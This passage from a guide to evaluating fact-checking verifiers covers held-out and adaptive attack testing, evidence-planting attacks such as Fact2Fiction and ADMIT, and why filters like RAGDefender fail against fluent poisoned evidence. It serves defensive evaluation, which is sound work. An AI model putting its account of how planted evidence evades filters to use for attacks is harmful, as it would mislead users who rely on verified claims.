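Allowing more manipulations can't lower the worst-case loss, so the risk under S is a lower bound on the risk under the larger set T. To learn how far apart the two risks are, the evaluator has to test attacks that the defender did not prepare for.

### How to hold back an attack family

An attack family is a group of manipulations that share a method. The test has five steps:

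1. Before anyone tunes the verifier, the evaluator chooses one or more families to hold back and records the choice.
2. The developers build or adjust a defence using the other families. They work with different claims from those in the final test, so that the defence can't benefit from having seen the claims.
3. The developers fix the verifier and all its settings.
4. The evaluator tests the verifier on the known families and then on the held-out ones, with the same audit for validity.
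5. The evaluator compares how much the defence helped against each.

The comparison also needs results for the undefended verifier, because a held-out attack family may be stronger or weaker than the others to begin with.

Suppose the operator in the invented evaluation wants to add a filter that discards suspicious passages before the verifier reads them. The developers learn about the hand-written, rule-based and model-generated attacks, but the evaluator withholds the three search-optimised combinations. The table gives invented success rates, corrected for invalid items.

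| Attacks | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 17 known combinations | 17% | 7% |
| 3 held-out combinations | 24% | 21% |

The filter cuts the success rate of the known attacks by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three points if the correlations are again 0.5. The drop for the held-out attacks is three points, with a margin of about five, so it could be due to chance. An operator who saw only the first row would think the filter had removed more than half the danger.

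Even without a defence, the known attacks' success rates poorly predict those of the held-out attacks here. The known attacks succeed 17% of the time on average, which underestimates the 24% success rate of the search-optimised attacks. The held-out combinations also need their own larger audit.

### The original tests on images

Kang, Sun and colleagues developed this kind of test for image classifiers in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). They define an unforeseen attack as one that the defence's designer doesn't know about and that leaves the image's true label unchanged. They reserve six attacks for testing, including simulated fog, simulated snow and warping, and advise developers not to train on any of them.

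They score a model against each attack at six strengths:

score = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies) ÷ (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack)

A score of 100 therefore means the model does as well as models trained specifically against that attack. The table shows results for a classifier that Kang and colleagues trained against attacks that could change every pixel by up to a small fixed amount.

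| Pixel limit in training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Score on the training attack | Average score on six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a limit of 4, training against one attack also helped against the others. Beyond 8, scores on the training attack and the held-out attacks diverged. A developer who tested only the training attack would choose a limit of 16, although a limit of 4 gives better results on both the held-out attacks and ordinary images.

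Training on more attacks did not solve this. The best model trained on a different pixel attack scored 50.7 on the held-out attacks, and training on both pixel attacks together raised this only to 50.9. The held-out attacks also had to be strong enough to reveal a problem. One trained model seemed to resist mild warping but failed when the warping increased, so an evaluator should test a held-out family at more than one budget.

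### Held-out tests on text

Later researchers applied the same idea to text, mostly to classifiers that detect malicious prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained such classifiers on 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts and measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. A classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.997 on unseen prompts from the datasets it was trained on. When Fomin held out each whole dataset in turn, AUC fell to 0.912.

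The classifiers had partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from. Many of the datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so anything that identified one of these datasets also showed whether the prompt was malicious. A separate classifier could identify the source dataset for 96.6% of the prompts.

A filter for planted evidence could take the same shortcut. If one language model writes all the planted texts, the filter may learn that model's style instead of signs of manipulation. Testing on a random fifth of the texts, held back from training, wouldn't reveal this because those texts would have the same style. The evaluator has to hold back everything written by one model or one group of people.

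Some defences do well on held-out families. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for prompts that try to extract a system's hidden instructions. The paper held out each of four attack families in turn, and the detector still caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks, with no false alarms. The detector may have learned something general about such attacks, or the four families may resemble each other.

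In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of attacks on computer networks, models seem to have detected unseen attacks more reliably when these resembled attacks in the training data. Every model detected one unseen family, distributed denial-of-service attacks, probably because the training data still contained ordinary denial-of-service attacks. For other families, the result depended heavily on the random choices made in training. One model detected 88.2% of unseen botnet traffic in one training run and none in the other four. If the developers train a defence, the evaluator should ask for several trained versions, because the result from a single version could be misleading.

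Results on held-out attacks also depend on the settings used. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), a new detector did better than a simpler one on held-out attacks at a high-sensitivity setting, but the simpler detector did as well or slightly better at the standard setting. Developers who can choose the setting after seeing the held-out results can therefore determine which detector looks better.

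### Filters that met a new kind of evidence

Qazi and colleagues show how existing defences for retrieved evidence can fail against an attack that their designers did not test. They used two fact-checking datasets. RAWFC has three labels and about 248,000 evidence sentences, and LIAR-RAW has six labels and about 627,000 evidence sentences. They used the language model Gemma 3 12B to write five misleading sentences for every training claim. These made up 3.1% of the contaminated RAWFC collection and 7.4% of the contaminated LIAR-RAW collection.

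The sentences followed 15 tactics, five each for inventing support for false claims, undermining true claims, and removing the nuance from partly true claims. They were a small share of each collection but filled up to 35.2% of the places in the search results because each one was closely related to a claim.

In single training runs, contamination cut the classifier's F1 score by a relative 1.1% to 15.2% on RAWFC and 11.9% to 46.9% on LIAR-RAW. The largest loss was the fall from 0.28 to 0.15 described earlier. Averaged over five runs, the loss on LIAR-RAW was still large, at 48% to 50%, but the loss on RAWFC was only about 7%, similar to the variation between runs.

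Qazi and colleagues then tested filters that each received 20 retrieved sentences and were meant to pass on the 10 least suspicious. TrustRAG and RAGDefender are earlier defences, and GLAD is the team's own. The ranges in the table cover two datasets and two retrievers, with results averaged over five runs.

| Filter | Planted sentences detected | Lost F1 recovered |
|---|---|---|
| RAGDefender | 27% to 38% | −34% to 8% |
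| TrustRAG | 54% to 72% | 47% to 73% |
| GLAD | 70% to 86% | 72% to 139% |

RAGDefender's designers had reported 94% on other attacks. Qazi and colleagues call the 94% both a detection rate and a detection accuracy, and accuracy can also count genuine passages that a filter correctly keeps, so the two results may not be directly comparable. But 27% to 38% is still poor, because a filter that discarded 10 of 20 sentences at random would remove half of the planted ones on average. By the same standard, TrustRAG was barely better than chance on LIAR-RAW, where it detected 54% to 55%.

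RAGDefender's negative recovery means the verifier did worse with the filter than without it, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. GLAD's 139% recovery is also partly due to chance, because a filter can't be expected to make contaminated evidence better than clean evidence.

The older filters look for passages with odd wording or an unusual position among the search results. Qazi and colleagues argue that text from a language model has neither, because it uses the same vocabulary and style as genuine evidence. Quan and colleagues argue more generally that a filter that relies only on the surface of a text relies on something the attacker controls.

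The experiment has three important limits. Only the training evidence was contaminated. One model wrote all the misleading sentences, and a better one might write text that is harder to detect. The attacker also did not adapt to the filters. Qazi and colleagues acknowledge the last two limits and call a test against an attacker who knows about GLAD the most pressing next step.

GLAD's designers did not hold out a family either. They tested it on the same contamination they had created to expose the other filters' weaknesses, so GLAD may have the weakness they found in RAGDefender. Holding back one of the 15 tactics would be a weak test, since the same model would still have written both the known and unknown sentences. Evidence written by another model or by people would be a better test.

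### An attack that follows the verifier's questions

A verifier's design can also look like a defence until an attack takes it into account. He and colleagues found that an older attack aimed at the whole claim reversed fewer verdicts in DEFAME and InFact, which split the claim into sub-questions, than in a simple system.

Splitting the claim weakened the attack in two ways. In InFact, fewer planted texts reached the verifier. When the planted texts equalled 8% of the genuine documents, they made up 63.2% of the retrieved evidence, compared with 88.1% in the simple system. In DEFAME, they still made up 83.9%, but most didn't answer the narrower questions.

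Fact2Fiction, the attack that He and colleagues built around the likely sub-questions and the system's justifications, removed most of the protection from splitting the claim. At the same 8% budget, it reversed 63.6% of verdicts in DEFAME (up from 42.4%) and 59.9% in InFact (up from 45.3%), close to the 65.7% in the simple system.

The attack still reversed 59.9% of DEFAME's verdicts when it predicted the sub-questions but did not use the justifications to decide what to contradict, so the justifications were not the main reason the attack worked. Hiding them from the public would therefore remove some of the attacker's advantage, but people would lose the explanation of the verdict.

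These budgets are large. The claims had an average of 823 genuine documents each, so even a 1% budget allows about eight planted texts per claim, twice as many as the stronger attacker in the invented evaluation can add. All the systems in the main tests used the same small language model, GPT-4o-mini, though He and colleagues report similar findings with two others.

They also tried a filter based on TrustRAG's method, which looks for groups of unusually similar passages. The table gives the share of verdicts reversed at the 1% budget.

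| Attack | DEFAME | DEFAME with filter | InFact | InFact with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | 33.5% | 10.0% | 35.8% | 13.9% |
| Sub-questions | 42.4% | 26.0% | 46.0% | 26.6% |

In DEFAME, the filter removed 70% of the older attack's successes but only 39% of Fact2Fiction's. He et al. suggest this is because texts about different sub-questions are more varied and so form less obvious groups. Fact2Fiction was not designed to avoid this filter, so an attacker who knew about it might do better than 26%.

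### Two kinds of transfer

Researchers use "transfer" for two different findings. An attack transfers between verifiers when texts written to fool one verifier also fool another, which an evaluator can measure by running the same texts on a different verifier. A defence transfers between attacks when it stops attacks other than those its designers used, which an evaluator can measure by running different attacks on the same defended verifier.

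Attacks often transfer well. Abdelnabi and Fritz, for example, found that using a different retriever from the verifier's weakened the attack only slightly. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested planted passages on four retrievers, 11 language models and four fact-checking datasets. The attacker refined the passages on a stand-in verifier and had no access to the real retriever or language model. The search results could also include genuine evidence, and only reversed verdicts counted as successes.

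Wu and colleagues report an average success rate of 86%, but their averages with genuine counter-evidence present are 80% for open models, 67% for reasoning models and 65% for commercial systems. For three verifiers that read 10 passages, the rate ranged from 21% to 85%, depending on the dataset, the verifier and whether the attacker planted one passage or five. The 86% average therefore seems a poor guide to a verifier that reads 10 passages, although the lower figures still show considerable transfer.

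Defences have transferred much less well in the tests on evidence. RAGDefender failed on fluent contamination, and the filter that He and colleagues tested lost much of its effect when the planted texts became more varied. This gives attackers an advantage, because they can reuse a text on many verifiers while a defender may need a new defence for each attack.

When an attack does badly on a new verifier, an evaluator might conclude that the verifier has a good defence, but the attack may only need adjusting. The older whole-claim attack transferred poorly to DEFAME, while an attack on the sub-questions did about as well there as on the simple system. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends running a transfer test with a stand-in as similar as possible to the real model, and checking that the transferred attacks succeed less often than direct ones. If they don't, the direct attacks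 are probably faulty.

### Attackers who know the defence

Attacks in a held-out family are new to the defender, but the person who wrote them may not have known about the defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats adaptive attacks as the most important part of any test of a defence and calls results against non-adaptive attackers "of very limited utility". An existing attack that succeeded against earlier systems may fail against a new one only because it needs a small change.

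The paper also recommends assuming that attackers know how the defence works. This follows an old principle of cryptography that the method can be public as long as the key is secret. A defence can rely on a secret only if the operator can easily replace it after a leak and attackers can't work it out from the system's answers. The exact rules of an evidence filter don't meet these conditions, since someone could learn them from repeated trials and the operator would then have to build a new filter. A fresh random choice of passages for each claim would meet both.

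Adaptive tests take more thought than held-out tests because someone has to study each defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines 13 defences that had appeared at leading conferences. For each defence, the researchers read the original paper for reasons it might fail, then developed new attacks from those ideas. Language-model defences also need adaptive tests. Fomin reports that Nasr and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 recent defences against malicious prompts.

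Such tests have begun to appear for retrieval systems. *GuardRAG* (2026) proposes a filter for poisoned documents and evaluates it with three published attacks and adaptive stress tests. One of its measures is how often at least three poisoned documents reach the top 10 search results.

*Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that language models make these evaluations harder. Tests on images usually limit how much each pixel can change, but someone attacking a language model can often write anything. Automated search also works badly on text, and people still find stronger attacks than programs do, so an automated adaptive test may miss weaknesses that a determined person would find. Companies also update closed models without notice, so a repeated test may involve a different system.

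Rando and colleagues are mainly concerned with general-purpose chatbots, where people have to decide whether an answer is harmful. Verifiers avoid part of this problem because they return a label, which is easier to score once auditors have settled the expected verdict. ADMIT and Fact2Fiction also suggest that language models can now do some of the creative work that used to require people.

Rando and colleagues discuss the objection that newer models are already harder to attack. They reply that average results may have improved while worst-case results have hardly changed, and that weak evaluations make it hard to tell. For scientific understanding, they recommend studying narrow, well-defined problems. Evaluating a verifier under a fixed threat model is one such problem.

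In the invented evaluation, the stronger attacker knows the verifier's general design, so that attacker should also know about the new filter. The evaluator could describe the filter to several people and give each the same number of hours and attempts, within the existing budgets. Their success rate belongs in a separate row from the held-out result. If they succeed less often than someone who knows nothing about the filter, the result is another hardness inversion and the test is incomplete.

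### Who chooses the held-out attacks

Evaluators can choose the held-out family only from attacks they know about or can invent. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their six attacks do not cover everything an attacker might do. The choice of family can also decide the result. Holding out every attack that edits existing documents is a much harder test than holding out one style of model-generated text while the developers train on another.

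If a verifier is built on a language model, the evaluator may not know whether an attack family is new to it. *Escalate or Close* (2026), which tests detectors of web attacks, points out that this depends on the model's pretraining data, which providers do not fully document. That data may include published attacks and the papers that describe them, so the model may have been trained on a family even if the evaluator withheld it from the developers.

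If the developers see the results on a held-out attack family and adjust the filter, that family becomes part of the attack set, and the next test needs a new one. Holding out each family in turn makes the result depend less on which family is chosen, but the developers have to rebuild the defence each time without using what they learned in earlier rounds.

Outsiders can reduce the evaluator's influence over which attacks are tested. In the invented evaluation, the evaluator could ask a separate team to devise an attack after the developers have fixed the filter, giving the team the threat model but not the list of 20 combinations. The evaluator could also wait and test the same version of the verifier on attacks that researchers publish later. Neither method gives a random sample of future attacks, because the outside team has probably read the same papers as the evaluator, and attackers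 who find something better have little reason to publish it.

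## Reporting what the attack set covers and leaves out

An operator who learns that 18% of the attacks succeeded still needs to know which attacks those were and which ones nobody tried. This information belongs in the evaluation report's coverage statement, which lists the attacks the evaluator tested and those they left out, and explains why they left them out and what follows from the results. A reader worried about a particular attacker should be able to look up whether the evaluator tested the verifier against that attacker.

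### What the statement contains

A full statement has nine items:

1. the system, including its version, retriever, language model, settings and document collection
2. the claims, including their number, labels and languages
3. the threat model
4. the attack combinations tested, and how the evaluator chose them
5. how people or programs made the manipulated texts, and how annotators checked them
6. how hard the evaluator searched for texts that work
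7. the result for each combination, with its margin of error
8. the attacks left out, with a reason for each
9. the events that would make the results out of date

The first item needs more than a product name, because changing the language model can alter the results, as it did in the GPE tests. Even a compressed copy of a model can behave differently. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, that quantised models, which store their numbers at lower precision to save memory and computation, keep the original's weaknesses and add new ones.

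A failed attack means little unless the reader knows how hard the attacker tried, so the statement should include the number of drafts, the hours people spent and the feedback they received. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, similarly recommends that evaluators who adjust a test between runs record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

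Reasons for leaving out an attack can be logical or experimental. Abdelnabi and Fritz give both kinds when they list which claim labels each attack can target. They exclude camouflaging for Not Enough Information claims on logical grounds, which will always hold. They exclude planting on true claims on experimental grounds, so a better attack could change that.

### Four kinds of evidence

An evaluator can have four kinds of evidence about an attack, and each supports a different conclusion.

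| Evidence | What the evaluator did | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Proved within a limit | Calculated that no manipulation within the limit can change the verdict | The verdict is safe from all such manipulations, including ones nobody has thought of |
| Tested by search | Refined texts repeatedly, looking for one that works | A success proves a weakness; a failure shows only that this much effort was not enough |
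| Tested by samples | Made a fixed number of texts without refining them | Texts made in the same way, for similar claims, would succeed about as often |
| Not tested | Nothing | Nothing about how often the attack would succeed |

Combining proofs of robustness with failed attack searches can hide how much is uncertain. Suppose, in another invented case, that an evaluator has a proof for 130 of 200 claims that replacing any two passages cannot change a voting verifier's verdict. For the other 70, a search finds no successful attack. The sentence "No attack succeeded on any of the 200 claims" is true, but an attacker who searches longer could still succeed on the 70. The evaluator should report the two groups separately.

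### The statement for the invented evaluation

All the names, dates and numbers in this statement are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Verifier 2.3, tested in September 2026 without the new filter. It reads the top 10 passages together as one text. The collection dates from 1 September. |
| Claims | 200 in English, 100 Supported and 100 Refuted, all with relevant evidence in the encyclopedia. The verifier judged all 200 correctly on the original evidence. |
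| Realistic attacker | Wants any wrong verdict. Knows the claim and the public documents. Can add 2 documents or edit 1 encyclopedia passage. |
| Stronger attacker | Has the same goal. Also has a copy of the retriever and knows the verifier's general design. Can add 4 documents or edit 2 passages anywhere. |
| Combinations | 20, fixed before testing: 11 for the realistic attacker and 9 for the stronger one. They include every allowed pair of options. |
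| Texts | One attempt per claim for each combination. Six combinations are hand-written, 3 rule-based, 8 model-generated and 3 search-optimised. |
| Search effort | Up to 50 drafts for each search-optimised attempt, scored by a stand-in verifier. Only the last draft went to the real one. Writers spent about 10 minutes per text and did not see any verdicts. |
| Checks | A program checked access and budget for all 4,000 items. Two annotators judged 100 of the 1,200 changed verdicts (kappa 0.75). After a third person settled the disagreements, 60 were valid. |

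The next table gives success rates corrected for invalid items, with the number of combinations in brackets.

| Attacker | Planting | Camouflaging | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 19% (9) | 6% (2) | 17% (11) |
| Stronger | 30% (5) | 6% (4) | 19% (9) |
| Both | 23% (14) | 6% (6) | 18% (20) |

The overall rate of 18% has a margin of error of almost five percentage points. About 13% of the items reversed the verdict, and the other 5% changed it to Not Enough Information. The last column understates the difference between the two attackers. The stronger attacker does much better at planting, but nearly half of its combinations use camouflaging, which rarely works.

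The evaluator also attaches the uncorrected results for each of the 20 combinations, which range from 36 to 88 changed verdicts out of 200. Readers can use them to look for unusually strong or weak attacks, or to calculate an average that suits their own situation.

None of the results in this evaluation are proved, because the voting proof does not apply to a verifier that reads its passages together. The evaluator tested 17 combinations by samples and three by search, but the searches ran only against a stand-in. The table below lists what the evaluator did not test, starting with the gaps most likely to affect the operator's decisions.

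| Not tested | Reason | How far to rely on the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who know about the new filter, and the filter's effect on untouched evidence | The filter is new | Not at all: both tests should come before the operator switches it on |
| Claims that no genuine source covers | The test has no Not Enough Information claims | Only if users seldom ask about obscure events |
| The other 88 combinations in the grid | They would take 17,600 more items | The reason is cost, so any of them could be dangerous |
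| Camouflaging by adding texts (36 combinations) | It barely worked in earlier tests | Partly: a different attack of this kind has disrupted retrieval |
| Claims in other languages | The operator's users write in English | Until the operator adds a language |
| Instructions hidden in documents | The operator tests these separately | Only if that test is recent |
| Long campaigns, or more than 4 new documents | They exceed the budget | Only while the subject attracts no organised group |
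| Control of the search software, or a full copy of the verifier | Ordinary security should prevent both | The operator can check |
| Reworded claims and poisoned training data | They are outside the threat model | They need their own evaluations |
| Methods nobody has thought of | Nobody can list them | This gap always remains |

The statement also lists the events after which the operator should not rely on the results without further testing.

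| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new retriever | All 20 combinations, with new texts for the 8 in which the attacker has a copy of the retriever |
| A new language model or new settings in the verifier | All 4,000 existing items |
| The filter goes into use | All 4,000 items, and new attacks by people who know about the filter |
| A much better text generator becomes available | The 8 model-generated combinations, with new texts |
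| Someone documents an incident unlike any of the 20 combinations | A new combination based on it |
| The monthly update of the collection | Whether the key evidence for each claim is still there |

Testing a change to the verifier often takes little work because the evaluator can reuse the existing texts and needs to audit only a sample of the new errors. A better generator requires more work, since the old texts no longer represent what an attacker could write.

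### What the results support

The next table lists sentences that the invented results support in the left column, and sentences that an operator or a journalist might be tempted to write instead in the middle column.

| Supported | Tempting but unsupported | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "About 18% of 4,000 manipulated items caused a valid error." | "The verifier resists 82% of evidence manipulation." | The items are not a random sample of what attackers do, and some of the other 82% were invalid tests. |
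| "Planting succeeded more often than camouflaging in this attack set." | "Camouflaging is not a serious threat." | In a further 17% of the camouflaging items, the attack destroyed the evidence. Users would still have received a wrong answer. |
| "At least one planting attack succeeded on an estimated 47 or more of the 200 claims." | "An attacker can change the verdict on 18% of claims." | The 18% is a share of items. The share of claims could be much higher. |
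| "The filter cut the success rate of 17 known combinations from 17% to 7%." | "The filter stops more than half of all attacks." | On three combinations that its developers had not seen, the rate fell only from 24% to 21%, which could be chance. |
| "The 20 combinations include every allowed pair of options." | "The evaluation covers the whole threat model." | The evaluator left 88 allowed combinations untested and made one attempt per claim for each of the others. |

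No test could support the claim "The verifier is robust to evidence manipulation," because it doesn't specify an attacker, a limit or a success rate. This is probably the most tempting claim to write.

A more useful sentence for the operator's website is "When someone with no inside knowledge added one or two pages or edited one encyclopedia passage, about 17% of attempts caused a wrong verdict." It is longer and less flattering, but readers can understand it and other evaluators can check it.

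### Percentages of an unknown total

Liu and colleagues found defences for 13 of the 53 published attacks in their survey, or 25%. Those 53 are only the attacks that researchers had thought of, tried and published, and that the survey included. Nobody knows the total number of possible attacks, so the 25% should not be read as the share of all possible attacks that verifiers have defences against.

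The percentage can also change even when no verifier has become more or less secure. If a researcher published 10 variants of an existing attack, the share would fall from 13 of 53 to 13 of 63, or 21%. If someone found a defence for each of the 53 attacks, the share would reach 100%, but every unpublished attack would still be possible.

The 13 attacks with a defence also need care, because the defence may not stop the attack. Three are attacks on claims whose only listed defence, CLEVER, was designed to correct for biased training data. Liu and colleagues note that CLEVER does not tackle these attacks directly, though it raises accuracy on the altered claims by about 10 points. For evidence attacks alone, the share is only two of 13.

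Grids of attack combinations cause the same error. The 20 combinations in the invented evaluation cover:

- 100% of the allowed pairs of options
- 42% of the triples of method, knowledge and budget
- 19% of the 108 allowed combinations
- 14% of the original 144 combinations

All four figures describe the same test. If the evaluator split "model-generated" into three options, one for each of three language models, the number of allowed combinations would rise to 162 and the third figure would fall to 12%. Testing all 108 combinations would still leave out any methods the evaluator had not thought of. A fuller taxonomy has the same limit. Vassilev and colleagues describe theirs as a starting point and do not claim that it is exhaustive.

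The evaluator should report each count with the set it comes from, such as "20 of the 108 combinations in our grid". NIST's AI 800-3, a statistical guide from 2026, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions like them. ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers the US government, reports that each needs its own calculation. For attacks, evaluators can usually calculate only the result on the fixed set, because nobody can define the population from which future attackers will choose.

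### What existing guidance asks for

None of the main guidance documents is a ready-made template for a coverage statement. The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2 (March 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This is a good basis for the threat model, but the taxonomy does not prescribe how to report which attacks an evaluator tested.

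Vassilev and colleagues also categorize attacks differently from the invented evaluation. They count both planting documents in a searchable collection and hiding instructions in a text as indirect prompt injection. The invented evaluation tests planting but not hidden instructions, so saying it "covers indirect prompt injection" would mislead. It is safer to describe what each attack changes.

Vassilev and colleagues also recommend evaluating a defence's robustness and accuracy together. In the invented evaluation, nobody has yet done this for the new filter.

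NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, covers how to choose benchmarks, run them, and analyse and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March, and the International Network's guidance of July 2026 still refers to the draft. According to DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), evaluators should record settings such as the model's reasoning effort, which also matters for a verifier built on a language model. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) lists "Report Qualified Claims" among the draft's practices, and this practice has a similar purpose to the table of supported sentences. The draft is about automated benchmarks, and NIST expects to publish separate guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

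The International Network's guidance comes closest to addressing what an attack set leaves out. It asks evaluators to define what they are measuring and acknowledge any aspects they exclude, but it does not cover adversarial testing or the interpretation of results. NIST published another draft, AI 200-2, in August 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations. The comment period ended on 6 October, so the draft may still change.

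The most detailed checklist is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed with 23 experts from government, universities, companies and other organisations (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). Version 1 covers tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. It was still current in October 2025, when *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used it to examine reports from three developers. The table compares STREAM's requirements with the coverage statement.

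| Coverage statement | Nearest requirement in STREAM version 1 |
|---|---|
| System and version | Exact model version and active safeguards, but no retriever or document collection |
| Claims and languages | Number and type of test items, with an example, but no languages |
| Threat model | The threat that the test is relevant to, but no attacker's access or budget |
| Tested combinations | None |
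| How items were made and checked | How the grading criteria were created, quality control, and agreement between human graders |
| Search effort | The techniques used to get the model's best performance, and the number of runs |
| Results per combination | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, and results under alternative conditions |
| Exclusions with reasons | None, except a reason for not using a human baseline |
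| Events that make the results out of date | None, though it asks for predictions of near-term performance |

STREAM has a different purpose, so these gaps are not faults in it. McCaslin and colleagues treat red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as a separate kind of evaluation. They expect STREAM could be extended to other subjects fairly easily, but extending it to evidence manipulation would require adding the missing items.

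A coverage statement should also meet two requirements from STREAM. The first is to state what evidence would overturn the conclusions and whether the evaluator recorded this before the test. In the invented evaluation, the conclusion that planting is the greater danger would be overturned if a larger audit found that camouflaging succeeded as often. The second is to report any notable disagreements about how to interpret the results. For example, an annotator who thinks that an anonymous page should count for as much as an established source would reach a different success rate.

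### Publishing the attack set

Publishing all 4,000 items would let others check the expected verdicts, repeat the test and run it on other verifiers. Without the items, readers have to trust the evaluator's choices, as they did with NewsGuard's unpublished questions.

The main argument for withholding items is that developers can tune a verifier to them, deliberately or by accident. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which develops AI benchmarks, says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale has a commercial interest in selling private tests, but the International Network also notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk that models have trained on them.

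An attack set for verifiers carries two further risks. Its texts are convincing false evidence, and texts that fool one verifier often fool others. A verifier that searches the live web might also retrieve the published texts and treat them as genuine evidence. The evaluator can reduce this second risk by publishing them in a locked archive that search engines cannot read. Each file can also include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that helps evaluators check whether a model has trained on the file. DCOD reports that the AI 800-2 draft recommends these strings.

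Evaluators have several options between full publication and secrecy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, sets out three levels for biological safety tests in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025). The public sees the main findings, sample tasks and the study's limitations. Trusted organisations also see the detailed methods and full threat models, and only a smaller group sees specific weaknesses and private datasets. A verifier's threat model should usually be public, though, because readers cannot interpret the results without it and attackers learn little from knowing that the evaluator allowed two added documents.

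An independent organisation could also keep the items and run the tests. NIST started such a programme in July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Developers submit their models, and NIST tests them on unseen data and returns the scores. The first tests are for models that process images as well as text, so a verifier would need a similar service of its own. For sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement in which the developer shows them to an independent organisation and includes that organisation's statement in the published report.

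The evaluator can also publish half of the claims with their attacks and keep the other half private. In the invented evaluation, each half would have 100 claims and 2,000 items. Suppose attacks on a later version of the verifier succeed 8% of the time on the public half and 17% on the private half. If the correlations between attacks on the same claim are again 0.5, the margin of error for this nine-point gap is about 6.6 points, so the gap would be good evidence that the developers had tuned the verifier to the public items.

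The split between public and private items has to be by claim, because a developer who has seen one attack on a claim also knows its correct label and genuine evidence. The evaluator should also keep at least one whole attack family private, to detect a verifier tuned to the style of the public attacks. Repeated testing makes the private half less reliable, because a developer who can submit a new version every day can keep whichever changes raise the score without seeing the items.

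For the invented evaluation, a reasonable arrangement is to publish the coverage statement, the annotation rules, the results for every combination, and the items for 100 claims. The search-optimised items should stay private even for those claims, because they help an attacker most and also serve as the held-out family. A university or testing organisation could keep the private items, confirm the results, and test new versions of the verifier a few times a year.

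### Whether long exclusion lists defeat the purpose

An operator may object that a statement like this makes every evaluation look worthless. The invented evaluation lists ten rows of untested attacks, and a competitor that publishes a single score with no exclusions will look better to a hurried buyer. This puts the honest evaluator at a disadvantage, even though the competitor's test probably has at least as many gaps.

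A shared standard would remove much of that disadvantage, because a missing list would then look suspicious. McCaslin and colleagues cite the CONSORT guidelines in medicine, which set out what a clinical trial report should include. Buyers can also apply such a standard themselves by asking every supplier the same nine questions.

If an exclusion list gives 60 disclaimers equal weight, readers will probably skip it and miss the two that matter. The evaluator can avoid this by putting the most important gaps first, grouping the rest, and giving a reason for each that readers can question. The list should cover attacks that a reader of the threat model might expect the test to include, and it needs only one row for attacks nobody has thought of.

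The evaluator has found hundreds of texts that changed a verdict, and those weaknesses exist whatever the excluded attacks would show. The operator can use the list of exclusions to decide how to spend the next part of the budget, which in this case should go to testing the filter on untouched evidence and against people who know how it works.
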